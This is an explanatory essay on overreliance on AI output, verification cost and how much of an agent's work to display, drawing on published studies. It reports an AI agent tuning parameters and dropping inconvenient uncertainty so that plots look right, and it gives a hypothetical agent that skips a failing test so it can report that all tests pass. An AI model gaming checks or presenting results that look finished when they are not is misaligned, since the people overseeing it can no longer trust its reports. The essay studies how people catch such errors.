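# Verification cost, explanation detail and overreliance on AI output

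## Overreliance, explanations and agent step displays

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI output that is wrong. For example, a doctor might follow a program's mistaken diagnosis, or a programmer might ship broken code because the AI's summary of it sounded fine. Explanations often haven't prevented this in practice, though for years they were the usual proposal, on the theory that people who can see the reasons for an answer should also notice when the reasons are bad. One suggested reason is that an explanation reduces overreliance only when it reduces the effort of finding errors. This idea now matters to designers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, because they have to decide how much of an agent's work to show users.

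### One physicist's review

In a March 2026 guest post for the AI company Anthropic, Harvard physics professor Matthew Schwartz described what checking an agent's work can involve. He had supervised the company's coding agent, Claude Code, through a calculation about the debris of electron-positron collisions, at a point where the standard approximations break down. He picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself and allowed himself only text instructions. By the end of the third day, the agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.5, had completed 65 of the plan's 102 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft soon looked professional, and the plots matched expectations.

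When Schwartz then read it properly, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors that made them differ. For a later plot with an uncertainty band, Claude dropped one source of variation for being too large, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. The worst mistake was in the central formula, which all the later results depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without modifying it. Schwartz didn't spot this right away either, and he needed hours to confirm it. Getting the results right took about a week.

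If he had accepted the early draft, he would have overrelied on the AI. By his account, the project still took only two weeks, when such a paper would usually take a year, but checking the work required someone who could have done the calculation himself.

The same thing happens with simpler work. In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t* (2026), the developer Roland Leth describes a feature on his website that notifies search engines when a page changes. It reported how many pages it had submitted, but it was counting attempts, and the search service was rejecting every one. He found out only because he was looking for something else. He writes that checking this kind of report took up most of the time he had saved. These two anecdotes show that the effort goes into checking, but they can't show how common such failures are.

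*Verification cost* is the time and mental effort a person needs to find out whether an output is right. In Schwartz's draft, it ranged from a glance to see that the plots looked good to hours for the central formula. *Explanation detail* is the amount of supporting material that comes with an output, such as reasons, sources or steps. More detail can lower the verification cost by showing a step that the reader can test, or raise it by making that step harder to find. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation at much greater length than in the paper, and had two other AI models check the result. He then went through it himself and, because he knew how to use the extra detail, found a few places where all three models had missed terms.

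### Measuring reliance

Most research on the subject uses a simpler situation than Schwartz's. An AI makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, sort the possible outcomes by whether the recommendation was right and whether the person took it. The standard measures follow from that:

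- *Overreliance* is the share of wrong outputs that people accept.
- *Underreliance* is the share of right outputs that people reject.
- *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it and happen to be following good advice.

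Researchers also want to know whether the person adds anything. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses *complementary performance* to mean that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either working alone. This is a natural goal, because involving a person doesn't improve accuracy if the team does worse than the AI alone.

A made-up example shows why it helps to keep these measures separate. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. One person reviews them without explanations, and a similar person reviews them with explanations. Every wrong recommendation they reject gets corrected, and every right one they reject is lost.

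| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 75% |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 84% |

Without explanations, the person gets 76 answers right by accepting the AI's output and 8 by correcting it, for a total of 84. With explanations, the total is again 84, from 79 accepted and 5 corrected. The explanations made the person more likely to accept both right and wrong output, and the three extra right answers cancel the three extra wrong ones. Accuracy alone would not reveal this change. The complementary performance test wouldn't reveal it either, since both columns pass if the person alone scores 70% and the AI alone scores 80%.

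Whether the cancellation is harmless depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the total damage rises from 124 units to 151. That seems a reasonable worry for software, where an accepted bug can reach customers, while rejecting a correct fix means repeating some work.

Counting how often people follow the AI doesn't solve the problem, because the same count can go with very different levels of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override it exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right. By the same reasoning, the 88 acceptances in the left-hand column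 above are consistent with any accuracy from 68% to 92%.

The term "appropriate reliance" can also mislead. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) measures it as the chance that a person agrees with a correct prediction or departs from an incorrect one, which amounts to the person's accuracy. By that measure, appropriate reliance is 84% in both columns, and the shift is again visible only in the separate shares for right and wrong outputs.

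Even a proper overreliance figure has a weakness, because some of the 12 wrong recommendations may be on questions the person would have got wrong without any AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this point about measures that count agreement, and describes an alternative called the switch fraction. People answer first, then see the AI's advice, and the researcher counts how often they change their answer to match. This isolates the influence of the advice, but it suits agents poorly, since people hand a task to an agent to avoid doing it themselves. A study of what explanations change can avoid the difficulty by comparing two similar groups, one with explanations and one without.

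A bigger obstacle to applying the example to agent work is that such work rarely comes as a single answer to accept or reject. Schwartz's draft contained many minor mistakes and one that undermined the whole paper, and he could send it back as often as he liked. For output like this, it is more useful to measure the *detection rate*, which is the share of errors that people find when they check, and *false alarms*, which are reports of errors in output that has none.

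### Agents, tool calls and traces

The software developer Simon Willison uses "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to ask the user something. In its example, an agent processing receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, pulls out the vendor and the amount, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy.

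A *tool call* is a single request from the model to use one tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then selects its next step. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a question about which files are in a folder may need only one or two calls, while reorganising part of a program and updating its tests can take dozens.

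The *trace* is the record the user sees of an agent's plans, tool calls and results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists what current systems include in it: an overview of the planned steps, descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, citations, and screenshots if the agent used a web browser.

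How much of this the user sees at once is a design decision. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix three failing tests in a program that reads dates. (A test is a short script that checks whether the code produces the expected result.) The agent takes ten steps:

1. It lists the project folder, which has 60 files.
2. It runs the 40 tests. Three fail, and the log is 200 lines long.
3. It reads the test file, 180 lines.
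4. It searches for the function that interprets dates and gets six matches.
5. It reads the file containing that function, 240 lines.
6. It changes two lines of the function.
7. It runs the tests again. One still fails. Another 200 lines.
8. It reads the sample data for the failing test, 30 lines.
9. It adds a line to the test file that tells the computer to skip the failing test.
10. It runs the tests a last time. 39 pass, one is skipped and none fail. Another 200 lines.

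An *expanded display* shows each step in full by default, so the programmer gets all the file contents, edits and logs, about 1,100 lines. A *collapsed display* folds the steps into summary lines that the user can open. The same ten steps might then look like this:

> Listed 1 folder, searched for 1 pattern, read 3 files
>
> Edited 2 files
>
> Ran tests 3 times

Step 9 disabled the last failing test, so with either display the agent could finish by truthfully reporting that no tests fail any more, even though the date function is still broken. The expanded display shows the evidence in a single line, about 920 lines down. The collapsed display shows it only after a click, and the summary gives little reason to click. A sharp reader might wonder why repairing one function required edits to two files, but most people probably wouldn't when they're tired late in the afternoon.

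Both displays offer the same information, but the verification cost comes from different tasks. The expanded display requires the programmer to read or skim a lot of text. The collapsed one avoids that reading but requires some idea of where to look. The displays also differ in *verifiability*, meaning how far an explanation lets a person establish whether the output is right or wrong. Anyone who reads the full text of step 9 can tell whether the output is right, but someone who sees "Edited 2 files" has to open it first.

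Real products combine summaries with detailed displays. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Claude Code by default collapses calls to outside services into a line such as "Called slack 3 times", and Ctrl+O opens a viewer with the detailed tool use. In fullscreen mode, users can also click a collapsed result to see the full output. A more minimal view, called focus, shows only the user's last request, a one-line summary of the tool calls with a count of changed lines, and the final response. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a planning document for another coding agent, also describes Claude Code as opening in a compact view, with Ctrl+O used to show the detailed one. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lists individual actions under each step of the plan, and collapsing a step leaves a summary of those actions.

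### What explanations were supposed to do

Even before AI agents, researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people, expected explanations to produce appropriate reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the intuition that a person who sees an incorrect explanation will look harder at the answer and be less likely to accept it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) describes a related expectation that explanations would make the AI's decision process easier to interpret and so help people judge when to trust its advice.

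Agent developers have adopted much of this reasoning. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of a manager who asks an agent to reduce customer churn and is baffled when it contacts the facilities team about office layouts. The agent's explanation, that customers whose sales reps sit in the noisy open-plan area leave more often, makes sense of the request and lets the manager check the claim before anyone changes the layout. The framework also describes the right level of detail as hard to find, because too little leaves people unable to judge the agent's progress and too much can overwhelm them.

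Controlled experiments test these hopes most directly. Researchers who know the right answers can give explanations to some participants and not to others, measure overreliance in each group, and attribute the difference to the explanations. Some experiments also vary how hard an explanation is to check, which tests the argument about verification cost. But the experiments are often unrealistic. Many of the tasks take minutes and end in one answer, and the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Experiments with chatbot answers and displayed reasoning steps use text closer to the long, fluent output of agents, though they still mostly concern single answers.

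Studies of people reviewing agent traces are the closest evidence on whether to use expanded or collapsed displays, but they are small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with twelve participants each, which is enough to learn how people check traces but too few to detect modest differences in accuracy.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Such usage records can show how often people approve actions automatically or interrupt an agent while it is working. They don't show whether someone read a step before approving it, or whether the finished work was good. Surveys can ask people whether they read the steps, but the answers depend on how accurately people remember and report their own checking.

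## Why the cost of checking should matter

People are selective about which AI suggestions they accept. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, and that they override a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. This care would be hard to explain if overreliance were an unavoidable result of how people think. The researchers propose that people choose how much effort to put in, mostly without being aware of it.

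In their framework, someone who sees an AI's answer can either rely on it or engage with the task. Engaging means doing the task alone or verifying the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. Each strategy takes time and mental effort and brings benefits such as pay or professional accomplishment, and people lean towards the one that seems to offer the best balance. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes engaging easier or faster, but not otherwise.

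That would account for some disappointing earlier experiments. In one, participants answered reading comprehension questions, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, participants judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photo. The explanation listed the ingredients, but judging each one and adding them up was about as hard as judging the whole plate.

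### Effort and accuracy

This idea predates AI advice by decades. Johnson and Payne (1985) started from the hypothesis that people choose a decision strategy partly for its accuracy and partly for the mental effort it takes. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) had a computer apply ten strategies to thousands of randomly generated choices. They measured effort by counting the elementary steps in each strategy, such as reading a value or comparing two values. The most thorough strategy scored every option on every attribute and weighted the attributes by importance. A shortcut that ignored importance took about half the effort and, in one type of problem, achieved 89% of the thorough strategy's advantage over choosing at random.

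Some shortcuts compared even better with the thorough strategy under time pressure. With the tightest time limit, the thorough strategy's score fell from 100% to about 20% in one type of problem, probably because it ran out of time before considering every option. A strategy that eliminated options one attribute at a time, starting with the most important, fell only from 69% to 56% on average. In two further experiments, people under time pressure changed their strategies in ways that largely matched the simulation results.

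A reviewer who skips part of a check isn't necessarily being careless. With ten minutes left, they might catch more by skimming everything than by reading the first third carefully. Economists use the related term "rational inattention" for when people leave some information unread because paying attention takes effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) uses this idea to model how people search with AI help.

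Vasconcelos and colleagues derive five predictions from their framework:

1. As tasks get harder, explanations reduce overreliance more, compared with showing only the AI's answer.
2. The less effort an explanation takes to understand, the lower the overreliance.
3. The more money a correct answer earns, the lower the overreliance.
4. People value an AI's explanations more when the task is harder.
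5. People value an AI more when its explanations take less effort to understand.

Testing the last two predictions requires a way to put a price on mental effort. Westbrook, Kester and Braver developed one in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (2013), which measures how much money people will give up to avoid a more demanding task. The experimenter offers a fixed reward for the hard task and a smaller one for the easy task, then adjusts the smaller reward until the person is indifferent between the two offers. Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted this method and tested all five predictions with mazes. The results mostly supported the predictions.

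### When a check pays for itself

A simple formula shows how the costs and benefits interact. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from Vasconcelos and colleagues. It uses six quantities:

- *a* is the chance that the AI is right.
- *d* is the detection rate.
- *h* is the person's own accuracy.
- *V* is the value of a right answer. A wrong one is worth nothing.
- *s* is the cost of solving the task alone.
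- *c* is the cost of checking.

Accepting the AI's answer without a check is worth *aV* on average. Checking costs *c* and changes the outcome only if the AI is wrong and the person notices, which happens with probability (1 − *a*) × *d*. The person then solves the task alone, which is worth *hV* − *s*. Checking therefore beats accepting when

(1 − *a*) × *d* × (*hV* − *s*) > *c*

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a check finds 90% of its errors, and the person working alone is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that a right answer is worth 10 minutes of the person's time and that solving the task alone takes 4 minutes. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.9 × (9 − 4) = 0.9 minutes, so a check is worth making only if it takes less than 54 seconds. If the AI improves to being right 98% of the time, the limit falls to 0.09 minutes, or about five seconds.

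That drop can raise the overreliance figure even if the person accepts no more errors than before. If a check takes 30 seconds, it is worth doing with the weaker AI, so out of 100 outputs the person catches 18 of the 20 errors and accepts 2. With the stronger AI the check isn't worth doing, so the person accepts everything, including the 2 errors. Overreliance rises from 10% of errors to 100%. Higher stakes justify longer checks, though. If a right answer is worth 100 minutes, a check is worth doing even with the 98% accurate AI, as long as it takes less than about a minute and a half.

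The formula also reproduces the first prediction, within limits. In an easy task that takes half a minute to solve, working alone is worth 8.5 and accepting the weaker AI's answer is worth 8, so people have reason to engage even without an explanation. In the four-minute task, working alone is worth only 5, so they have reason to rely on the AI. An explanation that permits a 30-second check raises the value of engaging to 8.4, which makes it the better choice. But if the task takes eight minutes to solve, the same check is no longer worthwhile, because a person who finds an error still has so much work to do.

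Agents change this last part because a programmer who finds a mistake can often send the work back, which might take one minute instead of eight. If the second attempt is right 90% of the time, a check is worth making if it takes up to 1.44 minutes. Agent work also has many parts, so the programmer can check some and accept others. In the earlier example of the agent that disabled a failing test, the programmer could have caught the problem by looking quickly at the edits to the test file, without reading the logs.

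The formula leaves out false alarms. If the person rejects one correct output in ten, each mistake replaces an answer worth 10 with one worth 5, and the original limit drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

### How extra detail changes the balance

Explanation detail doesn't appear in the formula because it has no fixed effect. It can lower *c*, raise *c*, or lower *d*. The table gives made-up values for each case, again with an 80% accurate AI and the four-minute task.

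| Detail shown | Cost of check | Detection rate | Limit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 90% | 0.9 | Accept |
| Points to the step worth testing | 0.5 | 90% | 0.9 | Check |
| Long, with the key step buried | 2.0 | 90% | 0.9 | Accept |
| Short and persuasive | 0.5 | 40% | 0.4 | Accept |

The persuasive explanation is as quick to read as the helpful one, but it makes wrong answers look right. People who check will still accept 60% of the errors. Real interfaces have both problems, slow checking and misleading explanations. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, notes that explanations and citations can require users to read sources extensively. It also cites work by Li and colleagues in which experts trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking visualisations.

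Persuasion can also change what people believe about *a*. Someone who thinks the 80% AI is right 95% of the time will set the limit at 0.225 instead of 0.9, and may then have little chance to discover the mistake. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds this into a simulation in which users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only by verifying, while unverified use gives them a noisier and more favorable impression. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it's plausible for agents, whose mistakes may surface weeks later or never.

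### Explanations that allow verification

Fok and the computer scientist Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached its answer isn't enough. This is a stronger claim than the one Vasconcelos and colleagues make.

Their main example is a maze where the question is whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", a person can check the answer only by solving the maze, so they must either trust the AI blindly or ignore it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They can keep the answers that pass and work only on the rest. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

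The path through the maze is like a certificate, the computer science term for evidence that makes a solution quick to check. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, which probably take exponential time to solve but whose solutions are fast to check. One such problem is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may require a huge search, but anyone can check a finished one by going through the links. The comparison is loose, since computers solve mazes quickly, but checking a path still takes a person less effort than finding one.

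Even in the maze, checking a path can prove that the answer is "yes" but not that it is "no", because another path might be legal. Much of the evidence in an agent's trace is also one-sided. A line that disables a test shows that the agent hasn't finished the job, but the absence of such a line doesn't show that the code works.

For most of the tasks in the research, explanations allow even less checking. An AI might label a film review positive and highlight the praise that influenced it, while the review's last sentence calls the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show how the AI reached its answer, but they don't establish whether the answer is right. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer. Both explanations are highlighted text, so a designer can't tell from the form alone whether an explanation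 will help.

Fok and Weld also divide appropriate reliance into two kinds. *Outcome-graded reliance*, the usual kind, is judged by whether each answer turns out right. *Strategy-graded reliance* is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI's expected performance is better than their own. They prefer the second because the first can count good judgment as overreliance. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the AI's answer makes sense, but the outcome-graded measure still counts it as overreliance when the AI errs. It would also count the person in the earlier example, who stopped checking the 98% AI, as overreliant whenever that AI erred.

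Outcome-graded reliance can also miss large differences in accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine an image-sorting AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let two people always tell when it is right. Both people have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, but one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so with the AI's help they reach 82% and 55%. Outcome-graded overreliance is still useful for comparing two displays of the same outputs. A strategy-graded score would require an estimate of how well the AI and the person can each be expected to do on every case, and researchers rarely have one.

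### Were the studies sorted to fit?

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. For each result, they mark whether the explanations enabled verification and whether the person and AI achieved complementary performance.

| Explanations enabled verification | Complementary performance | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
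| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five entries with verifiable explanations are the same five that Fok and Weld credit with complementary performance through explanations. They cover trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions in which people could interact with the AI. The chance of picking the same five at random from the 29 entries is about one in 119,000.

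Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but hindsight is a reasonable one. The results were already public, and Fok and Weld don't describe using raters who were unaware of them. Some of the labels could have been the opposite. For example, studies by Parrish and colleagues and by Bowman and colleagues both gave people help with hard multiple-choice questions, but the first has a "no" in both columns and the second a "yes" in both. The studies do differ, since people in the first read arguments that other people had written, while those in the second could interact with an AI and perhaps ask about whatever they doubted. But if the second study had failed, someone could easily have argued that chatting with an unreliable AI doesn't verify anything.

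The logical reasoning task from Bansal and colleagues is also hard to classify. Fok and Weld mark its explanations as not enabling verification, although a reader can in principle check a logical argument line by line. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the explanations were too complicated to understand. That is a sensible answer, but it makes the classification depend on how much effort checking took, and nobody measured that effort before classifying the explanations.

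Predictions made in advance are a better test, and Fok and Weld offer some. For the task of finding which of three exits has the shortest path from the start, they predict that drawing a path to the recommended exit won't produce complementary performance, but drawing the shortest path to all three will. This test is still imperfect, because three drawn paths make it easy to compare lengths but don't prove that each is the shortest way to its exit. If the AI tends to miss shorter routes, the extra paths may make a wrong answer more convincing.

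The theory could also be wrong about what makes explanations useful. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) start from a mathematical result that an explanation computed from the facts of a case and the AI's answer can't tell an ideal reasoner, who extracts everything from those facts, anything new. Explanations can therefore help only because people miss information they already have, and an explanation might draw their attention to it without helping them verify the answer.

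Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, which the table lists as a failure. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help people check the AI's answer, so at least part of the gain probably had another cause, such as closer reading. But the two papers define success differently. Guo and colleagues compare people with and without the explanation, while the table also requires the person and AI together to beat the AI alone, which was much better than people at this task. An explanation can therefore improve people's accuracy and still be listed as a failure.

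*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports another gain of this kind. Radiologists were more precise at identifying lung lesions with explainable AI than with an AI that gave no explanation. Whether this contradicts Fok and Weld depends on whether a radiologist could use the explanation to confirm a lesion, which again raises the question of who assigns the labels. A fairer test would measure how long a check takes and how many errors it finds before looking at reliance. The maze experiments come closer because they varied the difficulty of explanations within a single task and, in most cases, the researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand.

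### Biases as the cause

The main rival account is that overreliance comes from biases in how people think. With *anchoring*, seeing the AI's answer first pulls a person's own judgment towards it. With *confirmation bias*, people give too much weight to evidence that supports what they already believe, so they may treat an explanation as a list of reasons to agree. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a third problem, *automation complacency*, in which people are least likely to catch errors when a system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

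Complacency looks a lot like the behavior the cost account predicts. A reliable system has a high *a*, while tiredness and competing tasks raise *c*, and both make checking less worthwhile. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) separates the two by defining a rational agent as one that verifies only if the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of verifying. *Automation bias* then means skipping the check even when this condition is met. By this definition, a high acceptance rate isn't enough to diagnose bias without knowing the cost of a check and what it would have caught.

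The medical evidence is mixed. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. This fits the idea that verification cost increases overreliance. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns about prescribing errors, participants missed errors that the software missed and followed its wrong alerts, and neither harder tasks nor interruptions made any difference. A simple account based on verification cost would have predicted more mistakes in both conditions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes the findings on time pressure as similarly inconsistent.

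Varying the reward is a cleaner test of the cost account, which predicts that people will check more and accept fewer errors when the reward is higher. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi on anchoring and three other common biases, with no AI involved. They raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The students took 40% longer to respond, but their answers improved very little or not at all. In the maze experiments, however, a larger bonus reduced overreliance.

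The two results may be compatible. The students responded to the incentive by spending more time, as a cost account would predict, but the extra time didn't help them see their mistakes. In a maze, anyone who looks long enough can see that a path crosses a wall. In the formula, money can persuade people to put in the effort *c*, but it only reduces overreliance if *d* is high enough for them to find errors. Agent work has both kinds of error. A programmer who reaches the line with a disabled test will easily see the problem, but even a careful reader can miss a formula borrowed from the wrong physical system, like the one in Schwartz's draft.

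Some influences on reliance have little to do with the cost of checking. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants looked up information with a chatbot and could use fact-checking tools. Although 87% used at least one tool, participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. A friendly tone doesn't make a fact harder to look up. It may have made people think the chatbot was more reliable, or made them more inclined to agree, and the cost account covers only the first possibility.

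Studies of cognitive forcing functions, interface features that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, don't show which account is right. These features have reduced overreliance, which fits the bias account because they interrupt quick, intuitive judgments. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that they also make relying on the AI take more effort. Recording what people look at would be more informative. If people accept errors without opening the evidence, making checks easier might help. If they read the relevant line and still accept the error, the problem is persuasion or lack of knowledge, and showing the line by default won't fix it. For agents, logging which steps users open would be a start, though users may open a step without reading it.

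### Cheap output and scarce checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument from single decisions to the whole economy. They model the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. They argue that early AI products caught on where people could check the output in seconds, as with images and short pieces of code. With longer tasks, a growing share of work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to verify, and companies have an incentive to use it unverified. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how fast either cost is changing.

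If an agent produces 100 pieces of work a day and each takes half an hour to check, one reviewer can check 16 of them in eight hours. The other 84 have to wait or go out unchecked, even if each would be worth checking on its own. AI reviewers could do some of the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that these reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI they are checking. Schwartz saw something similar when three models all missed the same terms in his calculation.

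*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) applies the argument to research papers, which it says are hard to check partly because they are written as prose. An author turns a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into readable text, and every reviewer has to reconstruct that network before checking whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma proposes publishing the network alongside the paper, so that a reviewer can examine one claim and its support without working through the rest. This takes the author extra work once and is meant to save work for every reader who checks the result. An agent could similarly link each claim in its final report to the step that supports it, although someone would still have to check that the step supports the claim.

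## Experiments that add explanations to AI recommendations

Like links to evidence, the explanations that come with AI recommendations help only if people use them. In many early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI and its explanations than alone. But Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight such studies and concluded that in every one, the AI by itself would have done better than people working with it. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

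### An AI about as accurate as its users

In experiments published in 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave 1,626 online workers an AI about as accurate as they were. Two of the three tasks were to judge whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative. The third was to answer logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers selected items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the LSAT.

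Each participant judged 50 reviews or answered 20 LSAT questions, and found out after each one whether they had been right. Correct answers earned money. The review tasks also paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI. Some participants had no AI, and the rest saw one of these displays:

- **Confidence only:** the AI's answer and how confident it was, as a percentage.
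- **Top answer explained:** the same, plus highlights on the words that most influenced the answer.
- **Top two answers explained:** highlights for the AI's answer and for the alternative, in different colours.
- **Adaptive:** highlights for the AI's answer alone when its confidence was high, and for both answers when it was low.

Highlights can't show a logical argument, so the LSAT questions came with short written explanations that a researcher adapted from a test preparation book. The researcher also wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong options. To test whether better explanations would help with the reviews, one more group saw adaptive explanations with phrases that a researcher had picked by hand.

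On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. People with the AI's help also did better than either alone on the other two tasks. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer scored 88% on the beer reviews, and no type of explanation did significantly better than the answer and confidence alone on any task.

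The averages don't show that explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong about a beer review or an LSAT question. A review has only two possible labels, so anyone who mislabels one after a wrong recommendation must have accepted that recommendation. For beer reviews, the explanations therefore reduced underreliance and increased overreliance, as in the earlier made-up table of 100 recommendations. The LSAT result is harder to interpret in terms of reliance, because someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

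For book reviews, however, explaining the top answer improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and the researchers suggest that participants who saw the AI fail on easy cases learned to rely on it less. That's plausible, but the AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews, so it made only eight mistakes, and everyone saw the same eight. With about 100 people per display, the experiment measures reactions to those eight reviews quite well, but it is much weaker evidence about AI mistakes in general.

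The adaptive display made people agree with the AI less when its confidence was low. This didn't raise accuracy, partly because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. The display also gave both sides for many answers that didn't need it, since the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set that were shown this way.

On beer reviews, 70% of people rated the AI's help as useful when it included hand-picked explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only the AI's confidence, though their accuracy was no better. User ratings are therefore a poor way to find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors.

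Guo and colleagues reanalysed the review data and estimated that the effect of each explanation on accuracy was between a loss of two percentage points and a gain of one. They also calculated that the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. This makes sense for a task that took about 17 seconds per review, since someone who has read the review already knows most of what they could learn from the highlights.

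Few participants used the explanations to check the AI. Of 409 descriptions of how people had used it, 17 mentioned validating its reasoning and 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster. Hardly anyone used the LSAT explanations to check the AI, perhaps because checking an argument takes more effort, as the researchers suggest.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow it accordingly, without evaluating each explanation. Better explanations wouldn't help much if that were true, so the researchers tried cognitive forcing functions, which prompt people to think more carefully about a decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

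Participants saw a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They had about ten options for each choice, so random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A careful participant could catch this error by comparing the list with the photo.

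Two of the designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three others added a forcing function:

- **On demand:** the suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

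The analysis covered 199 people. These are the results for identifying the main source of carbohydrates:

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

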